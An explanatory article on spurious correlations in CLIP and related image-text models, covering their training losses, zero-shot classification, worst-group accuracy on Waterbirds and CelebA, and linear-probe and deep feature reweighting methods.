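# Spurious correlations in CLIP and other language-supervised image models

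## How CLIP classifies images and what a spurious correlation is

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a family of image-recognition models that OpenAI released in 2021. Most earlier image classifiers learned from photographs that people had sorted by hand into a fixed list of categories. CLIP learned from pictures on the web and the text that came with them, an approach called language supervision. This is useful because a user can write down any set of categories in English and have the model sort images into them with no further training. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 publicly available models of this kind. Such models are now used in image search, content moderation and text-to-image systems.

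A spurious correlation is a pattern in the data that helps predict a category but isn't part of what defines it. Ducks usually appear on water, so a model may treat water as a sign of a duck and fail to recognize a duck on a lawn. This mistake rarely shows up on an ordinary test, where nearly all the ducks are on water. Language supervision might reduce the problem, since the web shows ducks in far more settings than a hand-made dataset does, but captions of duck photographs often mention the pond, which could still lead the model to associate ducks with water.

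### Training on images and captions

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from public web sources. They first trained a network to write out each image's caption, but it learned slowly. A simpler model that predicted the caption's words without their order learned to recognise objects three times faster. Replacing word prediction with matching images to their captions made training another four times as efficient.

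CLIP does this matching with two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. These vectors are called embeddings. CLIP scales both embeddings to length one, so their dot product equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs (32,768 for CLIP). Within a batch there are $N^2$ ways to combine an image with a caption, and $N$ of them are real. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ for the embedding of its caption, and $t$ for a scale factor that the model learns along with everything else. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

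$$
\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)
$$

Each fraction is a softmax, a formula that turns a list of scores into probabilities. The first is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$.

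A batch of three invented pairs shows the arithmetic. The cosine similarities might be:

| | "a duck on a lake" | "a sparrow in the woods" | "a red bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the duck | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Photo of the sparrow | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Photo of the bicycle | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With $t=10$, the scores in the duck's row become 3, 2 and 0, and the softmax gives the correct caption a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^2+e^0)\approx 0.71$. The other two rows give 0.79 and 0.84. The same calculation down the columns gives 0.84, 0.67 and 0.84. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these six probabilities, about 0.25, compared with 1.10 for assigning equal probability to all three options.

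Now suppose an update to the weights raises the duck photo's similarity to its own caption from 0.30 to 0.40. The probability in the first row rises from 0.71 to 0.87, which lowers the loss. The reduction is the same whether the image encoder has become more sensitive to the duck's bill or to the lake, because the caption mentions both.

SigLIP, a successor from Google DeepMind, replaces the softmax with separate yes-or-no decisions. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat each of the $N^2$ combinations as its own small problem, with $z_{ij}=1$ for a real pair and $-1$ for any other:

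$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{sig}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}
$$

The three-pair batch is then treated as nine independent yes-or-no questions. In a large batch almost every answer is "no", so the loss includes an extra term $b$. It starts at $-10$, which makes the initial probability of a match about 1 in 22,000, close to the actual share of matches in a batch of about 32,000 pairs. (The formula above follows the paper's pseudocode. The printed equation gives $b$ the opposite sign, which does not fit that starting value.) Zhai and colleagues wanted a loss that needed fewer computing resources, and theirs clearly outperformed the softmax loss at batch sizes below about 16,000, with the gap closing at larger sizes. The change makes little difference to the problem of ducks and lakes, since neither loss has a term that separates an object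 from its surroundings.

### Zero-shot classification and linear probes

To classify an image, a user writes one prompt per class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". The text encoder embeds the prompts, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity wins:

$$
\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(f(x),\,g(p_c)\big)
$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ is the text encoder and $p_c$ is the prompt for class $c$. This is called zero-shot classification because the model sees no labelled examples of the task. SigLIP uses the same rule. *BiCLIP* (2026) describes the usual practice of applying a scale and a bias to the similarities before a softmax compares the classes. Both numbers are the same for every class, so they don't change which class is predicted.

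The wording of the text prompt somewhat affects CLIP's accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name raised accuracy on ImageNet, the standard thousand-category test, by 1.3 points. Averaging the embeddings of 80 different prompts raised it by another 3.5 points.

The alternative to zero-shot use is a linear probe, a linear classifier that an engineer trains on the embeddings of labelled images while the encoder stays frozen. For an embedding $u$, the probe computes one score per class, $W^\top u$, and picks the class with the highest score. Radford and colleagues point out that zero-shot classification has the same form, with the prompt embeddings as the columns of $W$. A probe can learn a spurious correlation from its labelled training set, but a zero-shot classifier has no such set, so any spurious correlation it relies on must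 come from pre-training or from the prompts.

### Core features, spurious features and groups

A core feature is a property of the object that defines its class, such as the shape of a bird. A spurious feature, such as the water behind a waterbird, accompanies the class in some data but doesn't define it. A spurious feature that a model uses to make predictions is a shortcut. A model's embeddings may record the background in great detail even if its classifications don't depend on the background.

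The standard way to look for shortcuts comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who divide the data into groups, one for each combination of a class $y$ and a value $a$ of the spurious feature. Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. A second spurious feature doubles the number, so UrbanCars, a benchmark that varies both the scenery behind a car and an object beside it, has eight. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier $h$ handles worst:

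$$
\text{WGA}(h)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[h(x)=y]
$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups, $D_g$ holds the test images in group $g$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise.

Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) uses a synthetic model for illustration, in which every data point has one coordinate that follows the label and another that follows a spurious attribute. The attribute agrees with the label on 90% of the training points and 50% of the test points, so a rule based only on the attribute would have those accuracies. It would always be wrong in the two groups where the attribute and label disagree.

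### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two datasets dominate this literature, both in the form that Sagawa and colleagues gave them. In the first, Waterbirds, the birds come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with a species name and a pixel-accurate outline for each bird. Sagawa and colleagues sorted the species into waterbirds (seabirds such as gulls and pelicans, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes) and landbirds (everything else). They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The validation and test sets split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so that there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

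CelebA is a large collection of celebrity portraits with yes-or-no labels for facial attributes. The task is to decide whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender, as recorded by the dataset's "Male" label. The correlation occurs naturally in the photographs, and the test set is about as imbalanced as the training set.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
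| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Not blond, female | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Not blond, male | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond, female | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond, male | 1,387 | 180 |

These counts come from *SAGE* (2026), which takes them from the datasets' own metadata, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) has the same numbers. For the two large Waterbirds groups, 3,498 and 1,057 are preferable to 3,486 and 1,069, which readers may also come across. The original paper doesn't show which version is right, since it gives only the total of 4,795 and the smallest group of 56, and both versions add up to that total.

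The correlation in CelebA is more one-sided than the one in Waterbirds. On the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that used only the background would be 95% accurate. On CelebA, a classifier that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be just 55% accurate, worse than the 85% from never answering "blond". About 24% of the women are blond, against 2% of the men, so 94% of blond people are women. People who are not blond divide almost evenly by gender. Using gender as a shortcut therefore mainly risks misclassifying blond men.

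The location of the cue in the picture also matters. In Waterbirds it lies outside the object, so an experimenter can paste the same bird onto another scene and see whether the answer changes. In CelebA the cue is gender, and no crop removes it while leaving the rest of the portrait intact. Blond men may also differ from blond women in hair length, styling and make-up at the same time. Because such traits are entangled with gender, they can partly substitute for a gender label. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to protect its worst group using labels for wearing lipstick and four less relevant attributes, but not gender. Worst-group accuracy still reached 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender label and 37.8% for a comparable network that ignored groups. A low score on blond men is therefore harder to attribute to a single cue than a low score on waterbirds in a forest.

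Both datasets have flaws. The species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) labels the Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood Pewee and the Eastern Towhee as "water" birds, though all three live on land. Their names contain the letters "tern", so a text search for terns probably included them by mistake. A model that correctly classified them as land birds would be marked wrong. The pasted scenes also look unnatural. CounterAnimal, a later benchmark, avoids this problem by using real photographs of animals.

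The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so a worst-group accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The margin is about four points for the 642 waterbirds on land.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which gives the background-only classifier an average of 95%. A plain average over the balanced test images gives it 50%.

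### How a model can show the gaps without training on either dataset

Sagawa and colleagues trained their networks on these lopsided datasets, so the networks unsurprisingly learned the correlations. CLIP's zero-shot classifier uses no labels from Waterbirds or CelebA, so it was not obvious that such models would fail in the same way, as Zhang and Ré (2022) note in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*. They report that these models often fail this way too.

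Under the zero-shot rule with two classes, the model labels an image "waterbird" when the image is more similar to the waterbird prompt than to the landbird prompt. As a simplification, we can split that difference in similarity into a part due to the bird and a part due to the background. For a duck in a forest, the bird might contribute $+0.02$ and the trees $-0.03$. The total is $-0.01$, so the model labels the image "landbird" even though the embedding represents the duck correctly.

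The background affects the result because of what the encoders learned from the web. Photographs of gulls tend to show the sea, and their captions tend to mention it, so training teaches the model to associate words for seabirds with pictures of water. More generally, Sarridis and colleagues argue that web-scraped pairs contain co-occurrence patterns, that training exploits them, and that zero-shot use has no later stage at which to correct them. They do not measure this explanation, though it seems the most natural one.

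The wording of a prompt can make CLIP rely more on a spurious correlation. The word "waterbird", for example, names the background as well as the bird. The UrbanCars classes, urban and country cars, have the same problem, so Sarridis and colleagues wrote prompts about sedans and pickups instead. A prompt with the spelling "blonde" can also suggest gender, because that spelling is traditionally used for women.

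*SAGE* provides some direct evidence that CLIP's image embeddings are organised around these cues. It groups the images of each class into clusters by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings, then checks how often the images in a cluster share the same spurious feature. The figure is 93.7% for Waterbirds and 98.2% for CelebA. The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence because leaving each class as one cluster would already give 86%. The same baseline for CelebA is 58%, so the embeddings there separate men from women almost completely, as one would expect when training captions so often include "man" or "woman". This does not show how much the separation affects a decision about hair colour, which also depends on the prompts.

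## Measuring zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA

Clusters in CLIP's embeddings show that they encode a bird's background or a person's gender, but not how often this changes a prediction. To measure this, researchers run the zero-shot classifier on every test image and compare its accuracy in the four groups. Published worst-group accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP models on Waterbirds range from about 26% to 70%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers set up the test.

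### The procedure, with a worked example

The tester first picks a checkpoint, which is one released set of trained weights. The architecture's name is not enough to identify a checkpoint, because models with the same architecture can be trained on different data. "ViT-B/16" is a vision transformer of the "base" size that splits an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. OpenAI trained a CLIP model with this architecture on its own image-text pairs, and OpenCLIP offers another trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion pairs from the web.

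The tester then writes the prompts, ideally settling the wording before looking at the test results, because trying many wordings on the test set can raise the score by luck. Zhang and Ré tried several templates for each dataset and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, a separate set of labelled images. This step involved no training, but they needed group labels to choose the prompt, so a user without those labels might do worse.

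Next, the model classifies every test image without using the group labels, and the tester computes the accuracy for each group. The procedure is deterministic, so repeated runs give the same result. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) therefore reports a standard deviation of 0.0 over five runs. This figure excludes the uncertainty from the choice of prompts and from having only 642 test images in each of the smaller groups.

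Last, the tester reports the lowest of the four accuracies beside an average. If $A_g$ is the accuracy in group $g$ and $w_g$ is the weight of that group, the average is

$$
\bar{A}=\sum_{g} w_g A_g,\qquad \sum_g w_g=1
$$

The weights may be the groups' shares of the training set, their shares of the test set, or a quarter each. Papers often don't specify which they use.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) reports all four group accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, so readers can calculate each kind of average.

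| Group | Accuracy (%) | Share of training images | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.1 | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Landbird on water | 90.5 | 3.8% | 38.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 70.1 | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| Waterbird on water | 88.3 | 22.0% | 11.1% |

The test shares follow from the group sizes given earlier, which add up to the 5,794 test images that Ranasinghe and colleagues used. Weighting by training group sizes gives

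$$
\frac{3498\times 99.1+184\times 90.5+56\times 70.1+1057\times 88.3}{4795}\approx 96.1
$$

and weighting by test group sizes gives

$$
\frac{2255\times(99.1+90.5)+642\times(70.1+88.3)}{5794}\approx 91.3
$$

With equal weights, the average is 87.0. Worst-group accuracy is always 70.1, but the gap between it and the average, which many papers report as a measure of robustness, is 26, 21 or 17 points depending on the weights. The average is highest with the training weights because they give very little weight to the two groups in which the bird and background don't match.

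The choice of average matters much less on CelebA. People who are not blond make up 85% of the training set and 87% of the test set, so either average mostly measures accuracy on them.

### Published results

In 2022, Zhang and Ré found large gaps between CLIP's average and worst-group zero-shot accuracy on Waterbirds. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, CLIP averaged 92.2% but scored only 36.6% on its worst group. The much larger ViT-L/14 did worse on both measures, at 87.3% and 25.7%. The gaps were smaller on CelebA, where ResNet-50 scored 81.9% on average and 74.0% on its worst group, and ViT-L/14 scored 71.9% and 62.1%.

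Researchers have since retested some of these models and tested several others. The table compares the 2022 results with figures from *SAGE*, Wu and Cai's *SegDebias* (2025), and Zaazou and Thomas. ALIGN is a CLIP-like model from Google, AltCLIP is CLIP with a different text encoder, and ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional design. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

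| Source | Model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | CLIP ResNet-50 | 36.6 / 92.2 | 74.0 / 81.9 |
| | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 47.0 / 88.8 | – |
| | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 34.0 / 88.1 | – |
| | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 25.7 / 87.3 | 62.1 / 71.9 |
| *SAGE* | CLIP ResNet-50 | 41.0 / 88.7 | 75.2 / 81.6 |
| | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.5 / 80.4 | 68.9 / 78.3 |
| | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.6 / 88.6 | 74.0 / 80.5 |
| | ALIGN | 50.0 / 72.3 | 78.2 / 82.4 |
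| | AltCLIP | 37.2 / 90.3 | 80.2 / 82.9 |
| Wu and Cai | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.5 / 69.1 | – |
| | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 25.8 / 79.8 | – |
| | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 45.3 / 84.4 | 72.8 / 87.6 |
| Zaazou and Thomas | CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION | 51.3 / 74.5 | – |
| | CLIP ConvNeXt, LAION | 47.2 / 75.3 | – |
| | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 50.9 / 72.4 | – |

Random guessing would get about 50% of each group right, so the LAION-trained CLIP and SigLIP 2 do about as well as chance on their worst groups. Most of the other models do worse than chance, so their mistakes in these groups must be systematic. The difference between 51.3% and 50.9% is meaningless because it amounts to fewer than three birds in a group of 642 images.

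Zero-shot worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 62% to 80%, much higher than the 37.8% of the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained without regard to groups. But zero-shot average accuracy is only 72% to 88%, compared with 95.8% for that network. Most of these zero-shot averages are lower than a classifier would score by always answering "not blond".

These papers contain two mistakes. In their introduction, Zhang and Ré write that a CLIP ResNet-50 classifies only 6.0% of the worst group correctly on CelebA. Their results table lists that figure for BREEDS Living-17, a benchmark of animal categories whose groups are subtypes, such as gibbons and gorillas within "ape". The same row lists 74.0% for CelebA. Wu and Cai write that blond women make up 49% of the CelebA test set. According to the dataset's counts, blond women make up 12%, and the 49% figure is for women who are not blond.

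### Why figures for the same model differ

CLIP ViT-L/14 appears three times in the table, with worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 25.7%, 27.6% and 45.3%. The ranking of models also changes between papers. Zhang and Ré found ViT-B/32 to be 21 points better than ViT-L/14, Wu and Cai found it four points worse, and in *SAGE* the two are level. Comparing figures from different papers is therefore a poor way to choose a checkpoint. It is safer to compare results within a single study, such as the one in which Sarridis and colleagues ran 194 models.

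Some of the disagreement may come from the weights. *SAGE* identifies its CLIP models by architecture, which leaves open what data they learned from. But ordinary changes in the wording of a prompt can also shift the worst group by ten points or more. *SAGE* compares three options: its standard zero-shot prompt, a template drawn at random from a list of 80 (averaged over three draws), and an ensemble of all 80. These are general-purpose templates, as opposed to prompts designed to remove a known bias. The worst-group accuracies for the three CLIP models were:

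| Dataset and model | Standard prompt | Random template | All 80 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 41.0 | 45.8 | 48.4 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 27.5 | 34.2 | 23.5 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 27.6 | 39.6 | 33.3 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 68.1 | 70.5 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 67.6 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 74.0 | 80.4 | 75.5 |

No choice of prompt is best everywhere. Using many templates is standard advice because it raises accuracy on ImageNet. Across the five models in *SAGE*, using all 80 templates instead of the standard prompt also raised average accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.1% to 89.7%, but mean worst-group accuracy didn't improve, going from 36.7% to 36.2%. One plausible reason is that the templates change the words around the class name but keep "waterbird", which suggests water.

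Changing the class names may have a larger effect. Ranasinghe and colleagues described each class by a list of species, such as "Laysan Albatross" and "Mallard" for waterbirds. They also changed the scoring by comparing the text with each location in the image separately and adding a third class, "background", to set aside locations that don't show a bird. Either change could explain why their worst-group accuracy is 70.1% when every other figure for an OpenAI model is below 50%, so their result shouldn't be ranked with the others. They warn that the results vary substantially with the prompts.

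Species names also conflict with the incorrect labels described earlier, since Ranasinghe and colleagues' list correctly counts the meadowlark, pewee and towhee as landbirds. On CelebA, Wu and Cai contrasted "blond hair" with "dark hair", although the second class contains everyone who isn't blond, including people with grey or red hair.

The test images and the kind of average can also differ. Zaazou and Thomas describe their test sets as balanced across the four groups in one place but refer to the official Waterbirds test set in another. Their accuracies by class suggest that they used the official set. The LAION-trained CLIP gets 76% of landbirds and 68% of waterbirds right. Weighting those accuracies by the official class sizes gives 74.2%, close to the reported average of 74.5%, whereas four equal groups would give 72%.

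A reader can sometimes work out the weights from the published numbers alone. Suppose a paper reports an average of $A$ and a worst group of $W$, both in per cent. The average is highest when the model makes no mistakes in any other group, so the weight of the worst group can be at most

$$
w_{\text{worst}}\le\frac{100-A}{100-W}
$$

For ViT-B/32 with all 80 templates, *SAGE* reports an average accuracy of 92.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 23.5%. Even if every other group were at 100%, the worst group could have a weight of at most 9.5% in that average. Every group makes up at least 11.1% of the Waterbirds test set, so the average can't be a simple mean over the test images, though weighting groups by their share of the training set would fit. The same holds for Zhang and Ré, whose linear probe on ResNet-50 embeddings has an average of 93.5% and a worst group of 7.9%, which limits the weight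 to 7.1%. Wu and Cai, by contrast, define their average as the mean over all examples. For ViT-B/16, the 88.1% in the 2022 paper and Wu and Cai's 79.8% are probably different kinds of average.

### Threshold errors and reliance on the background

A model can have low worst-group accuracy without relying on the background. CLIP answers "waterbird" when $s(x)$, the image's similarity to the waterbird prompt minus its similarity to the landbird prompt, is above zero. Its training does not ensure that zero is the right threshold for these two classes. If the landbird prompt is closer to bird photographs in general, $s(x)$ will be too low for every image, and the model will miss many waterbirds on any background. Reliance on the background instead creates a gap between the two groups of a single class, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

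Two invented models show the difference. In both, the scores within each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Model A ignores the background, and its mean score is 0.5 for waterbirds and −3.5 for landbirds. In model B, the bird contributes 1.25 in the correct direction and the background adds or subtracts 0.75, so the group means are 2 and 0.5 for waterbirds on water and on land, and −2 and −0.5 for landbirds on land and on water. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

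| Model and threshold | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, threshold 0 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| A, threshold −1.5 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| B, threshold 0 | 97.7 | 69.1 | 97.7 | 69.1 |
| B, threshold −0.25 | 98.8 | 77.3 | 96.0 | 59.9 |

At the usual threshold, both models have a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%. Moving the threshold fully corrects the problem in model A, but it can't improve model B's worst-group accuracy, because any change that raises accuracy on waterbirds on land lowers it on landbirds on water.

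Ranasinghe and colleagues trained a CLIP model on a public set of 12 million image-text pairs. It recognised 80.2% of waterbirds on water but 48.1% on land, and 71.7% of landbirds on land but 38.8% on water. The gap of more than 30 points within each class is strong evidence that the model relies on the background. They also built CLIPpy, a variant that keeps better track of where things are in an image. Worst-group accuracy alone misses most of the difference between CLIPpy and OpenAI's CLIP. CLIPpy scores 74.9% on its worst group, only five points above the 70.1% for OpenAI's CLIP, but its two waterbird groups are 2 points apart, compared with 18 for OpenAI's model.

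The LAION-trained CLIP that Zaazou and Thomas tested seems to have a wide gap too. Its worst-group accuracy is 51.3%, almost certainly on one of the waterbird groups. If the worst group were landbirds, the other landbird group would have to exceed 100% for the class to reach its 76%. The two waterbird groups are the same size and average 68%, so the better one must be near 85%.

OpenAI's CLIP appears to have both problems. With the two backgrounds weighted equally, it recognises 79% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds, and its accuracy differs between backgrounds in each class. If its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, as in the invented models, a better threshold would raise worst-group accuracy from 70% to about 82%, though this estimate is rough because the scoring is unusual. Gaps near 100% are easy to underrate. The gap between backgrounds is 8.6 points for landbirds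 and 18.2 for waterbirds, but under the same assumption the landbird gap requires a larger shift in the score (about 1.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.66).

Wu and Cai tested the influence of the background more directly. For each of 1,500 randomly sampled images, they calculated the difference in similarity for the whole picture and again with the bird masked out. The two values were positively correlated, as they were on CelebA with the hair masked out. The model thus tends to favour the same class for the background alone as for the full picture.

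In another test, the background was removed so that only the bird remained. Worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 rose from 45.3% to 56.5%, and average accuracy rose from 84.4% to 88.9%. Without a background, the two groups in each class should score about the same. If they do, these figures imply an accuracy of roughly 57% on waterbirds and 98% on landbirds, which is the pattern a misplaced threshold would produce. For this model and these prompts, the threshold seems to account for more of the shortfall than the background does. Some of the remaining errors may have other causes, because cut-out birds look unlike CLIP's training photographs and an automatic tool drew the outlines.

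On CelebA, the ViT-L/14 that Zhang and Ré tested had an average accuracy of 71.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.1%. Most people in the dataset are not blond, and the model scored at least 62.1% on the blond groups, so its accuracy on people who are not blond can be at most about 74%. It therefore labeled at least a quarter of them blond. Its worst group could well be women who are not blond, rather than the blond men whom the benchmark is meant to protect. Identifying the worst group would require the separate accuracies for all four groups.

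## Training a linear probe to see what the embeddings contain

When CLIP's zero-shot classifier labels a duck in a forest "landbird", the image embedding may hold too little information about the duck, or the text prompts may put too much weight on the trees. Zero-shot accuracy depends on both, so it can't separate these explanations. A linear probe can help because it replaces the prompts with a classifier trained on the same embeddings.

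### Encoded features and used features

What a linear probe can reveal depends on the images and labels that set its weights.

| Probe | Training images | Label to predict | What high worst-group accuracy shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The dataset as it comes, with its correlation | Class | A classifier trained on such data mainly uses the core feature |
| Group-balanced | Equal numbers from every group | Class | A linear classifier can read the core feature from the embedding |
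| Attribute | Any images with the right labels | Background or gender | A linear classifier can read the spurious feature from the embedding |

In a simplified example, an embedding has only two entries. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is +5 for a water background and −5 for a land background. A probe that uses only the first entry makes no mistakes, but one that gives the second entry more than a fifth of the first entry's weight misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. The second probe fails because it relies too much on the background, even though the embedding encodes the type of bird perfectly.

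*BiasFlow* (2026) reports this kind of split in real networks, ResNet-18 models trained on CelebA. One was trained with group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method of concentrating training on the worst group. It scored 86.3% on that group with its own final layer, but 40.7% with a new linear classifier trained on the same frozen encoder and the usual imbalanced data. Attribute probes could still predict gender from the encoders' embeddings with roughly 90–93% accuracy. Group DRO had produced a classifier that mostly avoided using gender, but the embeddings still contained that information, and a new classifier could use it.

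### Ordinary probes on frozen CLIP embeddings

Zhang and Ré found in 2022 that training an ordinary linear probe could make CLIP much less robust. With a ResNet-50 encoder, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 36.6% for the zero-shot classifier to 7.9% for the probe. On CelebA it fell from 74.0% to 11.9%, even though average accuracy rose from 81.9% to 94.7%. With ViT-L/14, the probe raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.7% to 65.9% but lowered it on CelebA from 62.1% to 28.3%.

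Even the ResNet-50 probe's average accuracy of 93.5% on Waterbirds is unimpressive. The probe was trained on a full set of labelled birds, yet a classifier that used only the background would probably get 95% on the same measure.

Probes on newer or larger models do better on Waterbirds, but none comes close to solving it. The 2026 figures below come from Zaazou and Thomas; Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, in *HSFM*; and Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*. All use the standard training set, with its 95% correlation.

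| Source | Frozen encoder | Worst group (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaazou and Thomas | CLIP ConvNeXt, LAION | 57.1 | 81.5 |
| Zaazou and Thomas | CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION | 61.6 | 79.8 |
| Zaazou and Thomas | SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 67.4 | 83.6 |
| Yazdan Parast and colleagues | CLIP ViT-H | 68.4 | 89.4 |
| Mertia and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | 73.7 | 88.5 |

The 73.7% isn't quite comparable with the rest because Mertia and colleagues gave the two classes equal total weight, although only 23% of the training birds are waterbirds. This weighting makes the probe more likely to predict "waterbird", which corrects the kind of threshold error described earlier without using group labels.

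For CelebA, the closest recent figure comes from a harder version of the dataset. Yazdan Parast and colleagues cut the training set to 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men, and 100 each of blond men and non-blond women, so that gender alone predicts the label 98% of the time. An ordinary probe on CLIP ViT-H scored 50.0% on the worst group, with a margin of error of about ten points because each group had only 100 test images.

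UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts at once, is harder still for CLIP. Mertia and colleagues found that in the worst group, where both the scenery and the nearby object conflict with the type of car, a probe on CLIP ViT-L/14 got 38.7% right (24 of 62), compared with 62.9% (39 of 62) for SigLIP ViT-L/16. The sample is small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Zaazou and Thomas also removed every mismatched bird from the training set, raising the correlation between bird and background from 95% to 100%. Worst-group accuracy fell from 61.6% to 24.5% for CLIP and from 67.4% to 21.9% for SigLIP 2. The encoders were frozen and the test images were the same, so the test embeddings cannot have changed, and the whole drop comes from the probe. When the correlation is perfect, the background predicts the training labels as well as the bird does.

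The choice of CLIP checkpoint made little difference here. In a separate set of runs at 100% correlation, ViT-B/16 models trained on four web datasets scored between 19.6% and 22.3%. The LAION model scored 19.6% in these runs but 24.5% in the main experiment, so differences of a few points between these probes mean little.

### Deep feature reweighting

If the bird is in the embedding, a probe should find it once the background stops predicting the label. This is the idea behind deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, developed for networks that had already learned from biased data. It works as follows:

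1. Take a trained network and discard its final layer. What remains is an encoder, and its weights stay fixed. With CLIP, the image encoder is ready to use as it is.
2. Take a held-out set of images with group labels, and keep an equal number from each group by discarding images at random. The official Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on each background. The smallest groups set the limit, which leaves 4 × 133 = 532 images.
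3. Fit a logistic regression to the embeddings $z_i$ of these $m$ images, with labels $y_i=\pm1$:

$$
\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\right)+\alpha\sum_k |w_k|
$$

4. Choose the penalty strength $\alpha$ by fitting on half of the validation set and testing on the other half, then refit with the whole set.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

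The penalty on absolute weights pushes many of them to exactly zero. This helps limit overfitting, which is easy when the embedding has more entries than there are balanced images. Kirichenko and colleagues also stress that DFR should discard images from the large groups instead of repeating images from the small ones. Even if repetition makes the groups equal in size, a classifier can still memorise a few dozen rare images and rely on the background for the rest.

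In the original experiments, DFR raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by about four points on each dataset. Some loss is natural, since the background helps on images that follow the correlation.

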